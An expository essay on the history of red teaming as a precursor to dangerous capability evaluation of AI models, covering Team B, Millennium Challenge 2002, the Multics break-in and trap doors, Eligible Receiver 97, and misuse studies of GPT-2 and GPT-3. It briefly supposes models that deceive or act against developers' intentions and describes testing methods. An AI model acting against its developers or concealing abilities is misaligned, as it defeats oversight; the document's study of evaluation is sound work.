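# Security red teaming and early studies of language-model misuse as precursors to dangerous capability evaluation

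## What dangerous capability evaluation is, and the language models of 2019 to 2021

Dangerous capability evaluation is the planned testing of an AI model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Developers usually do it before releasing a model, and they use the results to decide whether to continue training it, whether to release it and what safeguards to add. The practice took its present form around 2023, but it draws on earlier work. Armies, intelligence agencies and computer-security departments had long used red teams, groups that an organisation asks to act as its adversary or challenge its assumptions, and to report what they find. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers carried out misuse studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two text-generating models from the American company OpenAI, to examine how people with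 harmful aims could use the models and how well the models would serve them.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) make a detailed case for dangerous capability evaluation in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argue that developers do not choose a general-purpose model's abilities one by one. The abilities emerge in training, often unforeseen, so a company could build a model that is good at deception or weapons design without intending to. Tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness already existed, but very few tests covered extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming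 that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. The capability test deliberately does not measure how likely misuse is.

They use "extreme" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. The last category is broad enough to include "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", and the paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and manipulation alongside cyber-offence and the acquisition of weapons. Google DeepMind, the AI company where many of the authors worked, also has a capability level for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Machine-written propaganda, the main worry about GPT-2, is therefore a borderline case for dangerous capability evaluation.

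Such tests are now routine at the large developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks from more capable models. Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

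### Six features of a full test

Plenty of experiments with a model turn up something alarming without amounting to a dangerous capability evaluation. A full one has six features:

1. It names a severe harm to which the model might contribute.
2. It compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it.
3. The testers make a serious effort to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, which specialists call elicitation.
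4. Someone fixes a threshold before the results come in.
5. Other people, or the same people with the next model, can repeat the procedure.
6. A decision about training, release or safeguards depends on the result.

Most of this follows from what Shevlane and colleagues proposed, but the comparison with people who lack the model became prominent later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models to describe their testing and safeguards, shows how the features look in practice and where they are hard to achieve.

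One question Anthropic asks is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This is a threat model, an explicit statement of who might attack or misuse a system, with what resources and for what purpose. Testers can design a test from a question this specific, but not from one as broad as "Could this model be dangerous?"

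Uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, is what matters, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic had experts try to plan attacks with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, which shows how much these ratings depend on the rater. On an automated test of practical virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221, but this compares the model with people and does not establish how far a novice would get in a laboratory. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that developers disagree on what baseline to use, which makes their statements about added risk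 hard to compare.

Elicitation matters because a model can score low either because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Shevlane and colleagues recall the standard example, GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its intermediate steps could greatly improve its performance. Safeguards can also hide abilities, since a model that declines to answer scores badly whatever it is capable of. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biological tests on an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed. Outside testers do not always have access to such a version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the guardrails on a public version can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and they mention two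 outside groups that had less than a week with one of Anthropic's earlier models.

Fixing a threshold before testing guards against testers' own wish for a convenient answer. OpenAI first published its framework of thresholds in December 2023, well before any model came near the higher ones. A model can reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them, with no human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached this level and that it had held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections. It released the model on 3 September 2026 with the safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The result changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

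A numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the notable score on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company still wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can give meaningful help with weapons, and it applied the safeguards as though this one could.

Repeating a test is also harder than it sounds. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, the ranking of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 had led the other model by 0.59 to 0.56, but after the update it trailed by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considers such differences too small to matter, but a reader who had seen only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model knew more virology. OpenAI had a different problem with Astra, which scored 100 per cent on a public test of attack-writing. The company worried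 that the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

### Breaking in, misuse and ability

"Red teaming" now refers to work on several largely unrelated questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A company that runs a language model on its own servers may have security weaknesses that would let an outsider break in and read customers' conversations or steal the model. The company can look for these weaknesses with a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The test may find serious weaknesses without revealing anything about what the model can do.

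A person can misuse the model without breaching its security. A fraudster with an ordinary account, for example, may get it to write a thousand persuasive letters. How much harm follows depends on the fraudster's skill, the safeguards in place, and whether a low-paid human writer would have done the job as well.

Whether a model has a dangerous ability depends on what it can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical parameters but different safeguards. Their abilities are therefore the same, but a would-be poisoner's chances of success depend on which one they can access. A weak model that complies with every harmful request is easy to misuse but gives little help to those who do.

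In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize current practice for focusing on flaws in the model and neglecting the larger system of people, software and institutions in which it operates. The criticism also applies to dangerous capability evaluation, which is designed to examine the model. Shevlane and colleagues concede the point in part, since a model may become more dangerous when somebody connects it to tools that did not exist at the time of the test. They argue that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a society cannot prepare for an ability that nobody has noticed.

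### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The process does not check statements against a source, so a model like GPT-2 could produce a fluent news story about an event that never took place.

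The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the calculation. In training, a computer goes through a huge amount of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to give that word a higher probability. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) observed that larger models tend to write more coherently.

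The user can also adjust the probabilities before the next word is drawn. Suppose the text so far is "The minister resigned after the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only five words can follow. The figures are invented percentages.

| Next word | As the model gives them | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scandal | 50 | 73.4 | 34.8 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
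| vote | 25 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| report | 15 | 6.6 | 19.1 | 0 | 16.7 |
| storm | 7 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| piano | 3 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring, which raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.50 to 0.734 (0.25 divided by 0.3408, the sum of the five squares). At T = 2 it means taking square roots, which raises the probability of "piano" from 0.03 to 0.085.

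Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. In the example, "scandal" and "vote" add up to 75 per cent, which is below the threshold of 80 per cent, so nucleus sampling also keeps "report".

Sampling methods cut off very unlikely words because a text contains many draws. If every word carries a 3 per cent risk of being an out-of-place word like "piano", the chance that a passage of 200 words contains at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Nucleus sampling has an advantage over top-k because the number of words it keeps depends on the sentence. After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" 97 per cent. Nucleus sampling at 0.8 then keeps only "Paris", while top-k with k = 2 also keeps a wrong city. Where fifty words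 would do about equally well, nucleus sampling keeps about forty of them and top-k keeps only two.

The same model can thus look clumsy or polished depending on its settings, so a study of what GPT-2 writes is also a study of the settings the researchers chose. The output also varies by chance, so one prompt can yield many different texts, and a researcher who shows readers only the best of them is cherry-picking. A study of misuse may have good reason to allow this, since a propagandist would do the same, as long as the researchers report how many texts they discarded.

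### Steering a model, and the two models in question

A newly trained language model continues any text in any style, so it is of limited use to someone who wants one particular kind of text. There are two common ways to narrow its output.

Fine-tuning continues the training procedure described above from the finished model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Further training on a few thousand sports reports, for example, shifts the parameters until sports reports become the model's most likely output. Fine-tuning requires suitable texts, some programming skill, and either access to the parameters or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service.

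In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples into the input, say three headlines each followed by a short article, and then adds a fourth headline. The model writes an article for it because that is now the most probable continuation. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect ends with that input. Few-shot prompting takes no programming and works far better with large models than with small ones, so the skill needed to misuse a model can fall as models grow.

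OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and, out of concern about misuse, published its four versions in steps over nine months. They had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept these parameters private and offered GPT-3 as a hosted service, in which users sent text to the company's computers and got the continuation back.

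This difference in access mattered for misuse. Once a person had downloaded GPT-2, they could fine-tune it on whatever they liked and run it in private, and OpenAI could not take it back. With GPT-3, the company could monitor requests, close accounts, and decide which outside researchers could study the model.

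## Military and intelligence red teams: Team B and Millennium Challenge 2002

Armies had people play the enemy long before anyone spoke of red teams. In the early nineteenth century Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed Kriegsspiel ("war game") for the Prussian army. Officers moved blocks across a map, blue for Prussia and red for the enemy, while an umpire used dice and tables to decide each encounter. Majumdar and colleagues trace the red team to those colours. But the game mainly taught officers tactics, and the red player was not expected to criticise the army's plans.

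The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, ran Cold War simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The colours were soon used outside war games, when Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team examine which contractor should get an aircraft contract.

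A red team could play the adversary or argue against what its own side believed. Israel created a unit solely to argue after its analysts misread ample signs of the attack that began the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The unit was called Ipcha Mistabra, which means roughly "on the contrary". Of the two best-known American cases, Team B argued against its own side's view, while the red side in Millennium Challenge 2002 played the adversary.

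### Team B, 1976

Every year the American intelligence agencies gave the President an official assessment of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed these estimates had been understating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that a rival group analyse the same evidence. CIA director William Colby put the idea off. The board tried again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, the future president George H. W. Bush, agreed.

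The fullest account of the procedure is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). There were three B teams, one each for Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" now usually refers to the last. Members of the advisory board, who already thought the official estimates too mild, actively helped choose the people for all three.

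Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team on Soviet strategic objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the generals John Vogt and Daniel Graham attended the opening session on 18 August, along with William Van Cleave, Seymour Weiss and Paul Wolfowitz. Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy, who later took an active part. The Senate committee later found that the team reflected only one segment of expert opinion.

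Team B's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (December 1976), mainly charged that the estimators had read American ideas into Soviet behaviour. American planners thought in terms of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can win a nuclear war because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. Team B held that the Soviet leadership had never accepted this doctrine, meant to overtake the United States in strategic arms, and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war.

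Team B's predictions about weapons held up badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true figure was about 235. It had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in service. By this reasoning, both finding the system and failing to find it would support the conclusion that it had been deployed.

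Team B's reading of Soviet intentions is still in dispute. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*, thought it unsurprising that a panel with ominous assumptions reached ominous findings. A defender quoted in an encyclopaedia article on Team B concedes that the team made mistakes but claims that Russian sources have since proved it right on all the key issues. The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Soviet generals could plan to win a nuclear war if one came, as generals do, without the political leaders wanting one or expecting to survive it. Evidence about war plans therefore supports Team B on doctrine but doesn't settle its darker claim about Soviet aims.

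The advisory board's original complaint had a basis. As Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out in a separate statement to the Senate report, the estimators had wrongly judged first that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and then that it would not substantially exceed the American number. But a 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B was arguing for raising estimates that were already too high.

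The Senate committee examined only how the exercise had worked, not who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the technical teams had done well because they and the official analysts had debated and each side had given ground. There was little such exchange on Soviet objectives. The agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents, and Team B had spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The worst flaw was that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome.

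Three senators on the subcommittee attached their own views, and their disagreement is useful for thinking about how to choose a red team. Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, presented as analysis. He noted that the Defense Department already had more people on the official side than either the CIA or the State Department, so hawkish views were already represented. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the bias was intentional. To learn why earlier estimates misled, he argued, one should pick people who disagreed with them, just as a panel in 1962 should have included sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that proved not to exist. Wallop objected to the whole inquiry because he thought nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was accurate.

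Moynihan is right that a critic need not be neutral, since a partisan can find a real hole in an argument. But the board picked people who already believed the threat was greater than the estimates showed, so their report that it was greater should not be treated as new evidence. Bush could have learned more by also commissioning a panel of equally able doves and seeing which arguments survived both panels' scrutiny. Wallop's point has force in the long run, but in 1978 nobody had the Soviet archives, and the committee could check only whether the procedure was fair.

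No one was required to act on Team B's report. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". In a draft memorandum of February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a CIA official was still weighing whether to revere the report, throw it out, or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The report's influence came through newspapers and party politics. Details reached *The New York Times* on 26 December 1976, five days after the date on the official estimate. Nitze helped to found the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group whose members later served under President Reagan. Pipes's *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, placed it in a wider American turn away from mutual assured destruction. Secrecy made the leak more effective, because the public heard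 the alarming version first and could not compare it with the estimate it attacked.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for getting the American military services to fight as one force, ran the Millennium Challenge exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on instructions from Congress. More than 13,500 people took part, some manoeuvring with real equipment at nine sites and the rest fighting in a simulation that joined 42 computer models. Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) put the cost at $250 million, the figure that later accounts repeat.

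The scenario was set in 2007, in and around the Persian Gulf, where a rogue general controlled half of a Middle Eastern country. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with better information could defeat such an enemy quickly. This included operational net assessment, a method of pooling intelligence to predict how the enemy would react. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had told reporters beforehand that the exercise was free play and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win.

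Van Riper described the attack in his after-action report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue, the American side, had moved ships into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. He concluded that Blue was going to attack and decided to strike first. Because Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Red then fired missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft, overwhelming the fleet's defences within about ten minutes. Blue had missed good warnings. A mid-July intelligence summary had reported that Red seemed to be training for simultaneous missile strikes on an important American ship, and on 26 July Red had rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use.

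The usual figure for the losses is 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, as in Nate Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (2024). OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* gives 16. According to Van Riper's report, any count depends on who was judging. A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare assessed the damage from each hit and found major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The control group that ran the exercise then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them of either type. Someone later discovered that a software fault had kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated, which reduced the losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

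The control group "refloated" the other ships so the exercise could go on. Van Riper wrote that the group decided how many to refloat by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. From then on Red had less and less freedom. Only Blue's forces could start a fight during the night shift. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's units, some of which had to leave air defences switched on so that Blue could destroy them. Red's requests to use chemical weapons failed. When Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the control group had the Red troops on two of them surrender. From 5 August the group set the Red general's location in the simulation each day, until he was killed on 9 August in a raid the group had planned in advance.

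Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. He complained that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win, so nothing afterwards could be evidence for the concepts. Some of Blue's equipment also did not yet exist. Blue fired 117 missiles of one type, and Van Riper reckoned that the first 50 of these would not exist until 2008.

Kernan answered him at a press briefing on 17 September 2002, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He admitted that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed the way the exercise combined real and simulated ships. The real ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, so the simulation put their electronic counterparts there too, within sight of the enemy, when the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had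 also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because these were firing on simulated civilian traffic. A real fleet would therefore probably have done better, although a reporter at the briefing pointed out that the Navy had said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters.

Kernan also argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. The command had transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and real troops were waiting to be landed. In a war, Blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed elsewhere, but here it could do neither. The war-games expert Micah Zenko called the exercise corrupted in *Millennium Challenge* (2015), but he told Jones that the command was entitled to refloat the ships because it had a large event to run.

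Refloating the ships was reasonable, because the organisers had already learned what they could from the surprise attack and would have learned nothing more by sending thousands of troops home. The scripting afterwards is harder to defend, because the command still used the results it had arranged to assess its concepts. The command had also made a favourable assessment easy from the start. Van Riper quotes its analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept and did not include abandoning it as a possible result.

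The attack did have some effect. Major General Dean Cash, who led development of the concepts, said at the same briefing that he had known the strike was coming and had watched whether Blue's staff would notice. They did not, and he conceded that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts for adoption and held back operational net assessment for more work. But the command's 752-page official report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's own report stayed secret until 2024, eleven years after Jones requested it through the National Security Archive, a private institute that seeks the release of government records.

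Umpires had also overruled sinkings in an earlier war game. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), Japanese officers lost several carriers in a game they played before the Battle of Midway in 1942, and the umpires cancelled the losses to spare the planners' feelings. Japan then lost four carriers in the battle.

### From occasional exercise to institution

Cash said that an opposing force fights a unit to train it, while a red team attacks an idea and should start on the day someone first writes the idea down. On this view, Van Riper came too late. By July 2002 the command had spent two years and a great deal of money, and a clear defeat would have embarrassed everyone involved. Joint Forces Command had already used a red team on a smaller scale. The Joint Advanced Warfighting Program (JAWP, 2001) reported that the command's first joint experiment, in 1999 and 2000, tested new ways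 of hunting mobile missiles against an adaptive enemy.

The September 2001 attacks had meanwhile made the military and the intelligence agencies much more receptive to people who would imagine what an enemy might do. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, held its first meeting on red teams a week after Kernan's briefing. The Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) defined a red team broadly, to cover both playing the adversary and acting as devil's advocate. The Board found the Pentagon's record uneven and recommended more red teams, with guidance on good practice from the top of the department. Its conditions for success included a culture that tolerates internal criticism, independence combined with accountability, careful selection of staff, and leaders who take the results seriously. Team B had been independent but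 had a one-sided membership, and Van Riper had kept his independence for only a few days.

The CIA set up its Red Cell shortly after the September 11 attacks. Its analysts write speculative papers that challenge the agency's mainstream judgements and look at threats from unusual angles. Because they belong to the agency they criticise, they know its evidence and its blind spots, but they depend on it for their careers. The US Navy had used the same name in the 1980s for a unit that staged mock terrorist attacks on Navy bases. In 1986, some of that unit's members abducted and beat a civilian security chief, which helps explain why red teams now work under written rules.

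The Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which taught officers and officials to question assumptions, see a plan from other points of view and bring dissent into planning early. Majumdar and colleagues write that the school turned an improvised practice into a systematic method, which probably overstates what teaching can do. A course can spread techniques such as listing a plan's assumptions, but graduates still need commanders who will listen.

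### What a red team can establish

A red team can show that a plan is vulnerable by breaking it, but failing to break it is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound, because the team may have lacked skill, time, information or permission.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a plan has a serious flaw, and that the red team would find such a flaw six times out of ten. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 29 per cent (0.2 divided by 0.7). If the team would find the flaw only one time in ten, the chance drops only to 47 per cent, so the commander has learned almost nothing. No number of failed attempts brings the chance to zero unless the team is certain to find any flaw that exists. In practice nobody knows the team's success rate, and it differs from one kind of flaw to another. For example, a team of former naval officers may be excellent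 at sinking ships but never think of attacking the fuel supply.

Limits on what a red team may do further reduce its chance of finding weaknesses, and they tend to restrict the most surprising attacks, because those disrupt an exercise. Red's forces in the second half of Millennium Challenge had little chance of exposing a new weakness in Blue's plans, so Blue's victory was very weak evidence that the plans were sound. Similarly, an AI model's low score is weak evidence that it lacks a capability if testers made little effort to elicit it.

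A reported weakness also needs checking. Cash accepted that Van Riper's strike exposed an intelligence failure, but the strike gave a poor estimate of how many ships a real fleet would lose, because the defences were off and the ships were too close to shore. Team B offered another reading of the evidence without any test, even a simulated one, so the people who received it had to judge whether it was better than the reading they already had.

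## Testing computer systems by attacking them: Multics and Eligible Receiver 97

Locks and guards could protect a military computer's secrets as long as everyone who used it held the same clearance. Time-sharing changed this in the 1960s. A time-sharing computer switches between users at separate terminals so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves, while everyone's data sit in the same memory. A clerk without clearance could now share a machine with someone working on Top Secret plans, and only the operating system, the program that schedules the work and controls who may read what, kept the clerk from reading those plans. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the American military's concern with computer security from the arrival of time-sharing systems.

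In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of RAND. Its report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user had clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an open one with uncleared users on ordinary lines. The task force recommended that experts from outside the design and maintenance teams test each system before it handled secrets, and make some of their attempts to break in without warning. They should test it again periodically and after any major change to its hardware or software.

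The task force classified its report, although everything in it was available in a good technical library. In the foreword to the 1979 reissue, Ware recalled the worry that readers would mistake the report for official policy. The report stayed classified until 1975, and civil agencies and most of industry did not see it.

The armed forces were meanwhile sending small groups of specialists, known as tiger teams, to break into their own installations. A dictionary of hacker slang describes testers who left handwritten notes in safes saying the codebooks had been stolen. Other teams attacked computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which presented the views of a panel the Air Force had convened, noted that no known tiger team had yet failed to get in.

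According to the panel, this was because manufacturers had designed their systems to guard against accidents and had dismissed as unrealistic the idea that a customer would deliberately try to seize control. Anderson's panel instead assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system. It argued that designers could not add protection against such a user afterwards. They had to build the system around a component, later called a security kernel, that checks every attempt by any program to access data. No program should be able to alter or bypass this component, and it should be small enough to be proved correct.

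### Breaking into Multics

Multics was the best available candidate for such a design. Its developers at MIT had planned it from 1965 as a computing utility for many users with conflicting interests, and had made security a main goal. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted to run Secret and Top Secret work on one machine, so the Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics. Honeywell, which sold Multics commercially, declined because it considered the system secure enough already.

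Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had managed Anderson's study, and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, set out to show that Honeywell was wrong. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) covers their work between March 1972 and June 1973, and *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) looks back on it. Like the members of Team B, they knew what result they wanted, but other people could check their findings because a break-in either works or fails.

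Both men had worked on Multics at MIT but had left months before anyone considered an evaluation. They bought time on MIT's machine, as other customers did, under a contract that said the time was for security testing. They used no privileged accounts, but like every user at MIT, they could read the system's source code. Their rule was to do no real harm. They kept their notes and the passwords they had unscrambled in a safe approved for Top Secret papers, and encrypted their attack programs when not in use.

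Within those limits they tried to act like a foreign agent, reading or changing sensitive data without the operators noticing. They debugged each attack on a second Multics machine at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center before trying it at MIT, but they still crashed the MIT system twice through typing errors.

The two had less than half of one person's working hours between them, so they aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and administrative procedures. To test the hardware, they wrote a program that attempted one of 22 forbidden operations every minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the program exposed a design error that made the machine skip checking the user's permission during a rare sequence of instructions. According to Honeywell, engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then copied it to every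 other machine of that model.

The testers found three weaknesses in the software instead of one. In one case, the most privileged part of the system accepted information from ordinary programs without checking it properly. Another arose because the developers had removed a protection but never finished auditing the code that relied on it.

These holes also undermined the administrative procedures. Karger and Schell could change the system's record of who they were and act as any user, including the administrator, while the list of logged-in users still showed their own names. They could also reset the dates that were supposed to reveal when someone had tampered with a file. They copied the password file for completeness, but noted that an intruder who could reach it could already reach almost everything else.

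The attacks took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, not counting the hardware-testing program and the unscrambling of passwords. Finding the hardware flaw took 60 hours, and coming up with all the other attacks took 13. More than half of the total went into making the attacks convenient to use. Karger and Schell judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics could have done the same. Schell (2015), in an essay first published in 1979, repeated that such a break-in needed only normal professional competence. The figures leave out the time needed to learn the system. A stranger would spend longer on that than on the attacks, but not too long for a foreign intelligence service.

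Karger and Schell's most alarming demonstration used trap doors, hidden entry points made of a few instructions that do nothing until someone supplies a secret key. They planted one in the MIT system, and Honeywell removed it after the Air Force briefed the company in spring 1973. They planted another in the software for Honeywell's next model, the 6180, though it would have needed one further change to do any harm. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to customers, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon. An attacker could therefore rely on the manufacturer to deliver an entry point to the Pentagon's computer without breaking into that computer first.

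Karger and Schell write that nobody noticed the second trap door until about a year after their report came out, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message, although the report had hinted at the trap door. According to Multicians, a website run by one of the system's designers, nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180. The two accounts may disagree only about whether a disarmed trap door counts. Karger and Schell's version seems more likely, because they cite a history of the General Motors installation, on the same website, that describes the discovery.

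They also suggested that someone could hide a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, and that the trap door could reinsert itself whenever anyone rebuilt the system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built one and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure, but that it was considerably better than its competitors. They found that the Air Force could not open it to uncleared users, but that with improvements it could serve people cleared for Secret and Top Secret together, assuming none of them was hostile. Any wider use would require rebuilding the system around a security kernel. Their conclusions about the same system therefore varied with who might attack it.

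Honeywell made the improvements and shipped them to every customer. Earlier, it had issued a press release claiming that the Air Force had found a few problems, that all were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. Karger and Schell called this false. The project to build the kernel ended in August 1976, when Air Force Systems Command stopped all Air Force computer-security work.

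In 1983 the Defense Department issued criteria for rating the security of computer systems. According to Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, a system had to undergo a penetration test to qualify for the B2 rating or either of the ratings above it. Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985.

### Eligible Receiver 97

By the 1990s the Pentagon's computers were on networks, so an intruder no longer needed an account on a particular machine. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, cited Pentagon estimates of up to 250,000 attempts a year to penetrate military networks. According to AP, about 65 per cent of these succeeded, and the military detected and reported only about one in 150.

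From 9 to 13 June 1997, the Defense Department ran the exercise Eligible Receiver 97 without warning the defenders. The fullest public account is *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018). A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. The team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could get from the internet, so the exercise tested what a modestly equipped enemy could do.

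The scenario had three parts. In the first, the attackers targeted power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, and the red team showed that it could have compromised such networks. In the second, it actually penetrated military networks, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon and elsewhere. The third part, which remained secret for about twenty years, took place in the physical world. Participants playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea, and others took four civilians hostage at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii.

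Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it had. The break-ins seriously affected the command of American forces. Martelle notes that Abernethy and Michael Sare, the Navy captain who led the red team, have campaigned to declassify the records. Both have an interest in the exercise's reputation, and many of the documents remain heavily redacted. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, who was on the defending side, recorded that the defenders found it hard to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, and so could not decide whether the police or the military should respond.

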